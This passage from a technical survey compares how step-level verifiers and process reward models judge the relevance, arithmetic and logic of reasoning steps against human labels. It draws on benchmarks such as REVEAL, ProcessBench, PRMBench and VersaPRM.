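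ReasonEval's classes also don't separate relevance, mathematical accuracy and logical consistency. A miscalculation and a contradiction both count as negative, and so does a step that is both wrong and irrelevant, so its irrelevance isn't recorded. To score the three criteria separately, a verifier would need training examples labelled for each one, which PRM800K doesn't provide.

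## Do verifiers agree with people on each criterion?

A few small datasets have separate human labels for relevance, arithmetic and logic. They show how well verifiers agree with people on each criterion. They also show how well people agree with each other, which limits how closely any verifier can match the human labels.

### The 2024 human evaluation

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* compares the scores from its three prompts with the judgements of eight annotators. The annotators read solutions to problems from GSM8K, Coinflip and CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions. They said whether each step was relevant, whether its calculations were correct, whether it was logically consistent and whether anything was wrong with it. Vacareanu and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the human and verifier scores. This correlation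 runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship.

All three verifiers' scores correlated positively with the annotators' scores, each with a p-value below 0.0001, but the correlations for relevance and consistency were small. A low p-value only makes chance an unlikely explanation. With 1,500 steps, a correlation of 0.1 is enough for a p-value of 0.0001, even though it means the verifier's scores account for only 1% of the variation in the human scores.

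Arithmetic was probably easier to agree on because the annotators and the verifier had the same task. Annotators had to judge only whether a calculation was correct, and ignore whether it was the right one to make. For consistency, annotators usually had to decide whether a step followed from the question and the earlier steps, which is a stricter test than the verifier's, which looked only for contradictions with earlier steps. They would therefore sometimes disagree even if the verifier followed its instructions perfectly, and the study doesn't separate these disagreements from Falcon's real mistakes.

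Agreement between annotators also varied widely, even on arithmetic. Vacareanu and colleagues had noticed this in a pilot and clarified the guidelines, but the problem persisted. They suggest this is because people have different styles of reasoning. That seems plausible for relevance but less so for arithmetic, where borderline cases may be a better explanation. For example, one annotator might accept a correct sum that uses a wrong number from an earlier step, while another rejects it.

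### Why a weak correlation can still improve selection

Choosing chains by their combined score had raised accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points over random choice. To find out whether verifiers that agreed so little with people could produce such a gain, Vacareanu and colleagues simulated human and verifier scores with a known correlation. They counted a simulated chain as correct if more than 75% of its steps were correct.

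| Correlation between verifier and human scores | Correct chains chosen |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 19% |
| 0.075 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.15 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 72% |
| 1.0 | 98% |

A verifier whose scores correlate only weakly with quality still helps to select a chain, because selection takes the highest of many scores. Suppose that scores and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation r. The highest-scoring of 40 chains will then be about 2.16 × r standard deviations better than an average chain. If r is 0.15, the gain is 0.32 standard deviations, which would raise a 19% success rate to about 29%. The same correlation would be nearly useless for judging whether one particular step is wrong.

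The simulation makes the observed gains believable but doesn't show that they came from agreement with people. Perplexity accounted for much of the real improvement, and the effect of the checks varied across the three annotated datasets. Without perplexity, the checks beat random choice by 14.1 points on GSM8K and 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA 2.0, but did 6.0 points worse than random choice on Coinflip. A correlation that is positive across several datasets can still be negative within one of them.

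### REVEAL: facts, inferences and relevance

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* introduces REVEAL, a dataset of labelled steps from three language models' answers to questions. The questions cover general knowledge, sports and estimation problems, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The main part of the dataset has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, and five annotators labelled nearly every step.

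The annotators first decided whether a step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They judged whether an inference followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming all stated facts were true. They compared each fact with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. One example in the paper gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is correct, although the figure for Texas is wrong.

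Jacovi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. REVEAL's annotators reached 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on inferences, so they disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. REVEAL set aside any chain with a step on which no three annotators chose the same label. This removed 18% of chains, so the verifier scores below come from the clearer cases.

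The disputed steps help explain why people disagree. Of 52 disputed inferences, 42% involved a problem with a calculation or unit, 31% an unclear reference, 29% an invalid inference in an earlier step and 23% a dispute about relevance. Some fell into more than one category. Because calculation and unit problems were the most common, the varying agreement on arithmetic in the earlier study is less surprising.

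A low alpha can also be misleading when most labels are the same. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated models' reasoning about human rights cases on a five-point scale. Their ratings were within a point of each other 87% to 91% of the time. Alpha was still low because nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. REVEAL's labels for inferences are also skewed, with 87.5% marked correct.

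The relevance labels were too skewed to distinguish good verifiers from bad ones. Annotators called 98.6% of steps relevant, which leaves about 47 irrelevant steps in the whole dataset. Every model defaulted to answering "relevant", and Jacovi and colleagues left the results out of their main table because the F1 scores were near zero. The wording of the annotation task probably contributed to the skew, since annotators could mark a step relevant if its information "might be helpful".

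### How well verifiers matched REVEAL's labels

Jacovi and colleagues gave four language models worked examples of each task and averaged the results over five sets of examples. They also tested a smaller entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text supports another. The table gives macro-F1. In the last two columns, the model judged whether a whole chain was correct, either in one decision or by checking every step and rejecting the chain if any step failed.

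| Verifier | Facts | Inferences | Chain, one decision | Chain, from step checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| Entailment classifier (11B) | 88.4 | 47.3 | – | – |

All five did better on facts than on inferences. The language models tended to accept inferences whether or not they were sound. Jacovi and colleagues report F1 scores above 85% on correct inferences and roughly 33% to 47% on incorrect ones. PaLM 2-L must have scored above that range on incorrect inferences, since even with 100% on correct ones it would need at least 55% on incorrect ones to reach its average of 77.6%.

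The entailment classifier was the best at verifying facts, although Flan-PaLM is about fifty times as large. It was the worst at verifying inferences, where it tended to reject steps. Its macro-F1 of 47.3% on inferences is barely above the 44% that a verifier would get by accepting every step. It was trained to compare a simple claim with a passage, and this skill didn't carry over to conclusions that combine several earlier steps.

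Checking steps separately improved every language model's verdicts on whole chains, by 13 to 36 points. But about 80% of the chains in this test were flawed, which favours any method that rejects more chains. Most of the gain came from flawed chains, where F1 rose from 35–55% to 80–87%. On correct chains, F1 stayed between 30% and 56% whether or not steps were checked separately, so neither method reliably recognised sound reasoning.

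### Judging a step without seeing what follows

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, recruited six experts in mathematics education to label relevance and coherence. Their datasets, MRa-GSM8K and MRa-MATH, each contain 100 solutions by mathematical language models, half of them flawed. Three experts labelled every step in each dataset. A step was relevant if it was grounded in the question and addressed a necessary part of the solution, which is stricter than REVEAL's wording. A step was coherent if it followed logically from the earlier steps, which is close to what this report calls validity.

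The team's method, CaSE, gives a language model the question, the earlier steps and the step to be judged, but nothing after it. They withheld the rest to prevent hindsight, since a judge that knows whether a solution succeeds may change its opinion of the early steps. The comparison method showed the judge the complete solution. The table gives macro-F1 against the experts' labels, first with the complete solution and then with CaSE.

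| Judge | Relevance, GSM8K | Coherence, GSM8K | Relevance, MATH | Coherence, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.3 → 58.8 | 49.8 → 61.1 | 47.5 → 63.0 | 47.1 → 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.1 → 65.1 | 61.0 → 59.2 | 55.2 → 61.8 | 57.4 → 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.2 → 71.2 | 76.3 → 76.2 | 69.7 → 70.2 | 70.0 → 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0 → 72.5 | 72.5 → 76.5 | 69.8 → 69.9 | 65.7 → 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.3 → 73.7 | 75.9 → 77.2 | 70.4 → 71.1 | 69.5 → 69.6 |

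Hiding later steps helped the smallest judge considerably but made little difference to GPT-4o. With only 100 solutions in each dataset, gains of a point or less could easily be due to chance. The improvement was larger when judges assessed correctness, where GPT-4o rose from 74.5% to 78.8% on the GSM8K problems and Qwen2.5-72B from 71.9% to 78.8%.

With CaSE, the stronger judges scored about 70% to 77% on relevance and coherence, much better than guessing but far from the experts' labels. Plain accuracy makes the agreement look closer. GPT-4o's verdicts on relevance matched the experts' on 91.5% of steps from the GSM8K problems, but its macro-F1 was only 73.7%, because most steps are relevant and it was less reliable on the few that aren't.

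The expert labels also show that many flawed solutions were relevant and coherent at every step. Among the flawed GSM8K solutions, those that satisfied both criteria reached the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that the two criteria help in solving problems. The result is only suggestive, because it comes from about 50 solutions and those that satisfied both criteria may simply have contained smaller mistakes.

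### Filtering training data by criterion

Do and colleagues also used CaSE to choose training data. From 159,000 solutions by Google's Gemini, they selected 1,000 in which every step passed both criteria. They compared these with s1K, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had chosen from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality. They fine-tuned models of three sizes on each set:

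| Model size | Correct answers, s1K | Correct answers, CaSE selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.9% | 24.4% |
| 32 billion | 30.0% | 36.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions run three times, so the largest gain is about two more correct answers per run. The team also reports gains on two larger benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

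They also found that the models trained on CaSE's selection usually wrote more relevant and coherent solutions. This is weaker evidence because CaSE both selected the training data and graded the results. If CaSE wrongly gives higher scores to a certain style, models trained on its selection could learn that style and score higher for it. Even by this measure, the 8-billion-parameter model's relevance fell slightly, from 47.8% to 45.6%.

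### Newer judges

Judges released since then still miss many errors of reasoning and evidence. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in records of AI agents researching a question on the web. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original record higher than the altered copy, so ties counted as failures. The best of 14 judges, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 45.7% of 140 reasoning errors, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.4 and 19.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These judges probably gave many pairs equal scores, since choosing a winner at random would succeed half the time.

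Performance also depended on the kind of error. For mistakes in using search tools, GPT-5.4's success rates correspond to 10 of 11 structural errors but only 20 of 54 groundedness errors. These results come from judges that scored a whole record at once. When GPT-5.4 scored single steps, its success rate on reasoning errors rose to 55.7%.

Two people checked the planted errors and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement). They had a simpler task than REVEAL's annotators because they knew which error to look for. This suggests that people can agree well on whether a particular error is present, even if they disagree on whether a step is logical.

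Agreement between several models isn't good evidence that they agree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated the same legal reasoning as the human annotators. The models agreed with each other (alpha of 0.41) much more than the annotators did, but their shared pattern of ratings didn't match the human ratings. Averaging the ratings of more such models would make the scores more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

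### Separate criteria or one overall impression?

A verifier could match people fairly well on every criterion without distinguishing the criteria from one another. Human raters often let their general opinion of a work influence their marks for each quality, which psychologists call the halo effect. If a verifier did the same, a low relevance score might mean only that it rated the step poorly overall.

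In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate solutions from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, all in one reply. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning is internally consistent and has no hidden leaps. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other. Factuality scores correlated less strongly with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61.

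Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Brittlebench* with a stronger judge. GPT-5 Thinking rated the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 on logical coherence, completeness, clarity and justification of the answer, and gave an overall score. All the correlations were at least 0.9, so the team used only the overall score.

These correlations could come from a halo effect, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that the criteria overlap. Pathak and colleagues instruct the judge to lower faithfulness for unjustified leaps and coherence for missing connections, so a single gap in an argument should lower both scores. They also define utility to include correct calculations, although usefulness and correctness are different.

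The other explanation is that solutions good in one respect tend to be good in others. A weak model often writes steps that are false, disorganised and useless, while a strong one may avoid all three faults. Averaging strengthens this pattern. If the 54 combinations are compared by their average scores, as the description suggests, the correlations mostly reflect differences between strong and weak models, so they are weak evidence that the judge can recognise a step that is relevant but false.

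*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines the same problem in essay marking. A judge's marks for different qualities had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human markers on one set of essays. The paper attributes most of this correlation to real differences in ability, since a good writer tends to do well on everything. After trying to remove that effect, the researchers found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than people, but they consider the question unresolved.

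Using a separate prompt for each criterion is a sensible precaution because it prevents one score from influencing the next in the same reply. It can't remove a bias that affects every reply, such as a preference for fluent text. Vacareanu and colleagues used separate prompts, as CaSE does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also bases its main results on judging one criterion at a time, partly because of earlier evidence of halo-like effects in language models.

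A more direct test would change one property of a step and record which scores change. For example, adding a true but useless sentence to a solution should lower its relevance score but not its arithmetic or consistency scores. Pathak and colleagues report a similar contrast that occurred naturally. Some solutions by the model Phi-4-Reasoning reached the right answer and then repeated themselves at length, and the judge gave them 5 for factuality but 2 or less for faithfulness and utility. The judge can therefore separate at least some criteria when the contrast is obvious.

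### Which skills transfer between criteria

The survey by Lee and Hockenmaier asks whether a verifier that is good at judging one criterion is also good at judging another. They compared published results for many verifiers, treating each verifier as one data point with two performance scores:

| Pair of criteria | Source of the scores | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and groundedness | REVEAL | Weak |
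| Validity and coherence | PRMBench, a set of deliberately altered solutions | Strong |
| Validity and utility | *ProcessBench* and best-of-N selection | Moderate, R² = 0.69 |

These correlations measure something different from the ones in *Filtered Reasoning Score* and *Brittlebench*. A verifier could be 90% accurate on both relevance and validity even if its two scores for a given step were unrelated, because many relevant steps are invalid and many valid steps are irrelevant. If most verifiers were equally good at both tasks, skill at one would predict skill at the other without any halo effect. Lee and Hockenmaier therefore warn that a high correlation doesn't make two criteria duplicates.

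It is also uncertain whether validity and groundedness are only weakly linked. In REVEAL's scores for facts and inferences in the table above, the correlation is 0.08 across all five verifiers but 0.68 without the entailment classifier. Five data points are too few to be sure, but the weak correlation seems to depend largely on that one specialised model. Among the general language models, those that were better at checking facts also tended to be better at checking inferences.

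Three nearly identical scores do little harm beyond wasted computation if someone only wants to rank whole solutions. Pathak and colleagues found that ranking models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four criteria, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But someone repairing a solution could respond to a false report of irrelevance by deleting a necessary step that has a simple arithmetic error.

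A judge can agree well with people overall without separating the criteria. Pathak and colleagues had 10 people rate 500 solutions, and GPT-4o-mini's scores were within a point of theirs 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Two sets of random ratings spread evenly over a five-point scale would be within a point of each other 52% of the time, so the judge did better than chance. But these figures combine all four criteria, so a judge that gave each solution a single overall mark could also do well on them.

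### Errors outside the three criteria

In the 2024 study, less than 2% of the errors that annotators marked fell outside the three criteria. In REVEAL, 77.3% of chains contained a factual step that the sources didn't fully support, and only 18.5% contained an incorrect inference. The two results aren't directly comparable as measures of how much the three criteria cover, because they count different things on different kinds of problem.

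The 2% is a share of errors, while the 77.3% is a share of chains, which tends to be larger because one unsupported step is enough to count the whole chain. REVEAL has about two factual steps per chain, and the sources fully supported 43.8% of those steps. If support for each step were independent, about 81% of chains would have at least one step without full support (1 − 0.438²), close to the actual 77.3%.

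An unsupported step isn't necessarily false, either. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that had no support in the paragraphs their search found, and only 19 were false. In 13 of the others, the paragraphs were relevant, but a reader would need further knowledge or reasoning to confirm the step, such as knowing which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. In six more, the search found nothing relevant. The estimation problems made this worse because they were chosen to be hard to answer from Wikipedia.

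Even so, false facts were common. About 39% of factual steps had no support. If 19 in 40 of those were false, the false ones would make up roughly 18% of all factual steps, and steps that the sources contradicted would add to that.

Such errors are rarer on the 2024 study's problems. GSM8K and Coinflip supply nearly all the facts a solver needs, so a wrong fact usually conflicts with the question, which the annotators counted as an inconsistency. CommonsenseQA 2.0 depends on outside knowledge, but the annotators had no sources to check against. They may have missed false claims that sounded plausible, or marked them under one of the three categories. The study therefore shows that people could fit most of the errors they noticed into three broad categories, mainly on problems where outside facts matter little.

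The prompts are narrower than those categories. In the Texas example, every step is relevant, no calculation is wrong and no step contradicts another, so all three checks should pass the chain even though it has a false premise and a false answer. The checks can also miss bad inferences. In another chain from the REVEAL paper, the premises are that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and the conclusion is that a black widow would have a use for peaches.

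A language model can test the validity of the spider example using the question and the earlier steps, but to test whether the Texas example is factually true, it needs reliable knowledge or an outside source. REVEAL's results suggest that finding the right source is a large part of the difficulty. When Jacovi and colleagues supplied a paragraph, the better verifiers reached a macro-F1 of 81% to 88% in deciding whether it fully supported a claim. The best score was lower, at 70.7%, when verifiers also had to distinguish claims the paragraph contradicted from claims it just didn't support. A general-purpose verifier must make that distinction to reject false statements without also rejecting true ones that its search didn't confirm.

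## How well do verifiers find wrong steps, in mathematics and elsewhere?

Some tests require a verifier to find the errors in a solution. Others only require it to help choose the right answer from several attempts, which it can do well without finding many errors. Most of the evidence on finding errors comes from mathematics, while most of the published gains in other subjects are in choosing answers.

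### Locating the first error

*ProcessBench* contains 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications as errors.

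In one problem, the solver has to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but states that cos θ = cos (180° − θ). This is false because the two sides have opposite signs, and it leads to an answer of 28 instead of 152. QwQ-32B-Preview found the error by trying the formula with an angle of 30°.

Zheng and colleagues prompted ordinary language models to give the number of the first wrong paragraph in each solution, and compared them with process reward models. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error for some of these models, followed by two verifiers that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released in January 2025.

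| Verifier | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Trained | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Trained | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
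| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

In 2024, the best prompted models beat every process reward model at finding wrong steps, especially on olympiad problems. The comparison somewhat favoured the open prompted models, since each was scored on the most common of its eight answers. Prompted models can also use later steps when judging an earlier one, which a classifier that reads from left to right can't.

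Training a given model as a verifier makes a large difference. When only prompted, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 19.9%, far below the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifiers in the table, which are built on it. The prompted 72-billion-parameter version averaged 45.5%, also far below its trained counterpart. But o1-mini, with only a prompt, beat even the trained 72-billion-parameter verifier, so general reasoning ability can matter more than special training. The prompted 72-billion-parameter mathematics model also scored well below the general Qwen model of the same size, so skill at solving mathematics problems isn't enough.

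### Missed errors and false alarms

Verifiers with similar F1 scores can fail in different ways. These are the two shares behind some of the scores on Omni-MATH:

| Verifier | First error located | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct (prompted) | 19.0% | 96.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (prompted) | 55.7% | 68.0% |
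| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| o1-mini (prompted) | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The prompted mathematics model almost never rejects a flawless solution, but it locates fewer than one error in five. Skywork's verifier also locates errors poorly, and it rejects 58% of flawless solutions, so its warnings are very weak evidence of an error on problems this hard. QwQ locates far more errors than the verifier trained on PRM800K, but it also rejects more than twice as many flawless solutions.

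### Which errors are hardest to detect?

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,216 solutions that, unlike *ProcessBench*, records what kind of error a step contains. GPT-4o created the faulty solutions by rewriting fully correct ones from PRM800K to introduce one of eight kinds of error. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted over 92% of the changes. A ninth class contains only correct solutions, which take different routes to the same answer.

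The score is a weighted combination of F1 on all steps and F1 on wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50. The last column of the table shows GPRM-14B, the verifier that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues introduced in *GPRM* in November 2026.

| What the solution contains | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | o1-mini (prompted) | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.4 | 65.6 | 69.5 |
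| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 63.7 | 64.8 |
| False statements | 84.8 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 80.3 |
| Contradictions between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 76.1 |
| Rules that don't apply to the problem | 81.3 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| False claims made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 72.3 | 82.6 |
| Missing conditions | 81.6 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| Subtly altered statements | 82.1 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
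| No errors | 96.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 74.6 |

The scores of prompted and trained models were much closer here than on *ProcessBench*. In the original results, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking tied for first at 68.8, just ahead of the largest Qwen verifier. The team tested o1-mini on only 394 cases to save money, so its scores for individual classes are rough.

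Circular reasoning and missing conditions remain the hardest errors to find. GPRM-14B is 16 or 17 points behind people on both, compared with about 4 points on false statements. A step with a missing condition fails because it doesn't follow from what came before, though it often contradicts nothing and contains no wrong calculation. The three prompts of Vacareanu and colleagues don't directly check whether a step follows.

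Qwen's verifier scored low on redundancy because it learned to judge whether steps are correct. Redundant steps are correct, so it accepts them, but this test counts them as errors. ReasonEval-7B, which also learned to recognise redundancy, scored 61.0 on this class, the highest of the 14 process reward models that Song and colleagues tested. Its overall score was only 60.1.

A verifier can score high on the class without errors by approving everything, so high scores there are little evidence that it can find wrong steps. The prompted MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on this class and 49.4 overall, slightly worse than guessing. Several process reward models had a milder bias toward approval. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but identified only 21.2% of wrong ones.

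GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of correct steps and catching 58.2% of wrong ones. Even so, in a solution with 11 correct steps and 2 wrong ones, it would raise about 1.9 false alarms and 1.2 justified warnings on average, so most of its warnings would be mistaken.

GPT-4o wrote the faults, so they may differ from the mistakes models make naturally. The test is still useful for comparing kinds of error, since the faults were all added to the same pool of correct solutions.

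*PRMBench* also shows that a verifier's success at choosing right answers poorly predicts its success at finding errors. Song and colleagues had seven verifiers choose among eight solutions to MATH and OlympiadBench problems. Math-Shepherd's verifier chose right answers 74.3% of the time, although its *PRMBench* score of 47.0 is worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 on *PRMBench* but chose right answers 73.4% of the time. Across the seven verifiers, the rank correlation between *PRMBench* score and success at choosing answers was −0.05.

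### The state of the art in late 2026

Trained verifiers have improved slowly on *ProcessBench*. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a paper from September 2026, the Qwen verifier from January 2025 still had the best overall result, although the paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH part.

GPRM takes a different approach from most process reward models. To judge a step, it reads the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and everything that comes after. It then writes an analysis that covers four points:

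- whether the step is consistent with earlier steps
- whether later steps make reasonable use of it
- whether it still serves the question
- whether its logic and calculations are correct

GPRM was trained in two stages. First, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, inserted errors into mathematical solutions and wrote analyses for GPRM to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded GPRM for correct verdicts on hard examples from PRM800K.

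The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM averaged 75.8% on *ProcessBench*. The gains over strong baselines that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues advertise, 5.4 points on *ProcessBench* and 7.8 on *PRMBench*, are margins over one competitor, R-PRM. In the same tables, GenPRM, which is half the size of GPRM, scored 74.3% on *ProcessBench*, 1.5 points behind GPRM, and 67.4 on *PRMBench*. The comparison also leaves out the largest Qwen verifier, which scored higher on *ProcessBench*, at 78.3%, but is about five times as large as GPRM.

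All these results are well below the 87.9% that o1-mini achieved in 2024. The other prompted models in GPRM's *ProcessBench* comparison also date from 2024. Current frontier models are far more capable, so one of them with a simple prompt would probably beat every trained verifier in these comparisons. Small trained verifiers are still useful for checking millions of steps cheaply.

GPRM's result depends heavily on seeing the steps that follow the one it is judging. Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.3% on *ProcessBench* when it could see later steps and 56.3% when it could not. On *PRMBench*, the difference was only 1.3 points. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also found that, without later steps, the verifier flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases and missed the error altogether in 13.2%. With later steps, it flagged the wrong step in only 15.7%.

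The GPRM team explains that a step can look like a mistake until later steps show that it was a useful detour. But GPRM may also be relying on the final answer. During reinforcement learning, the team extended flawed solutions past the first error and kept only the extensions that ended in a wrong answer, so a wrong step was always followed by a wrong answer. Do and colleagues hid later steps from their judges to prevent this sort of hindsight. The 521 *ProcessBench* solutions with right answers and wrong steps would be a good test, but GPRM's main results don't report them separately.

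Reading ahead adds only 9.6% to the text that GPRM processes when the solution is already complete. It raised the total by 71.7% when GPRM guided a solver step by step, because the solver had to extend every candidate step into a full solution before GPRM could judge it.

Most of these scores also come from problems with a single checkable answer. Hard2Verify, a 2025 benchmark, has human labels for the steps of frontier models' solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems. To pass, a step must be both correct and properly justified. Most open verifiers did worse on it than the leading commercial models, much as they had on ProcessBench.

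### Mathematics verifiers in other subjects

MR-Ben, a set of 5,975 cases with human step labels, tests error finding in several subjects, including physics and biology. Pisano and Navigli report that the finished 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier scored only 28.2% on its non-mathematical parts, far below the verifier's *ProcessBench* average. The two tests differ in more than subject, so poor transfer may not explain the whole gap, but a verifier that scores this low is not general-purpose in any useful sense.

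Most other evidence on transfer concerns how well verifiers help choose answers. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used up to 150 questions from each of 14 categories in MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the team chose an answer by a vote that weighted each solution by its lowest step score.

A Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K improved on a plain majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry. It gained less than 0.4 points in biology, law, history and philosophy. It did best in subjects whose questions often involve calculation, which suggests it learned to check mathematics rather than reasoning in general.

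### VersaPRM: training on many subjects

As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues propose training on solutions from all 14 categories. They took 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 solutions to each, and kept 84,098 solutions after removing those that were too long or had no readable answer. Llama 3.1 70B then looked for the first bad step in each solution. Its instructions defined a bad step as one that is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or likely to derail the solution. The team labeled the bad step −1 and the steps before it 1, and discarded the steps after it.

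The labelling model also received the right answer. The team checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the model's verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of its verdicts that a solution was flawed. When the model had neither the answer nor the definitions, those figures fell to 7% and 62%. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, and even then it probably mislabels about a quarter of solutions.

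VersaPRM is a Llama 3.1 8B classifier trained first on PRM800K and then on this new data. The table compares the gains of VersaPRM and the Qwen verifier over majority voting, in percentage points.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain, Qwen verifier | Gain, VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Engineering | 51.7% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
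| Computer science | 55.8% | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Health | 63.4% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Business | 61.3% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0% | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 0.3 | 4.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives the Qwen verifier's gain in law as 1.3 points, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to Math-Shepherd.)

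VersaPRM did better in every subject, though some gains are small. Each subject has about 150 questions, so the gain amounts to two more right answers in history and about eleven in law.

Zeng and colleagues also checked whether VersaPRM had merely adapted to the format of MMLU-Pro questions. They trained one verifier on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random mixture of the same size. The verifier trained on the mixture did better in mathematics and elsewhere, so variety seems to help. Subject knowledge probably matters too. A version built on a Qwen mathematics model did worse than the Llama version, which the team attributes to Qwen's weaker general knowledge.

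The test is limited because its questions come from the same dataset as the training questions, and the same model wrote the solutions to both. It also counts only right answers, so it doesn't measure whether VersaPRM finds the step where a legal argument fails. VersaPRM may partly have learned which answers tend to be right, since the labelling model saw the right answer and had to mark as bad any step that contradicted it.

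### ContextPRM: training on how steps connect

*ContextPRM* (2025) uses the same base model and solutions as VersaPRM, but changes what the verifier reads and how the training steps are labelled. It aims to teach the verifier to judge whether each step follows properly from the one before, on the theory that logical flow is similar in every subject even though the facts differ.

In training, the verifier reads only the question, the previous step and the current step. For the first step, the question takes the place of the previous step. Each step of a solution becomes a separate example. This is less context than most process reward models receive, and it resembles the methods that give a verifier only the premises of a step. But in a long argument, the relevant premise is often in a step before the previous one, which the verifier is not given.

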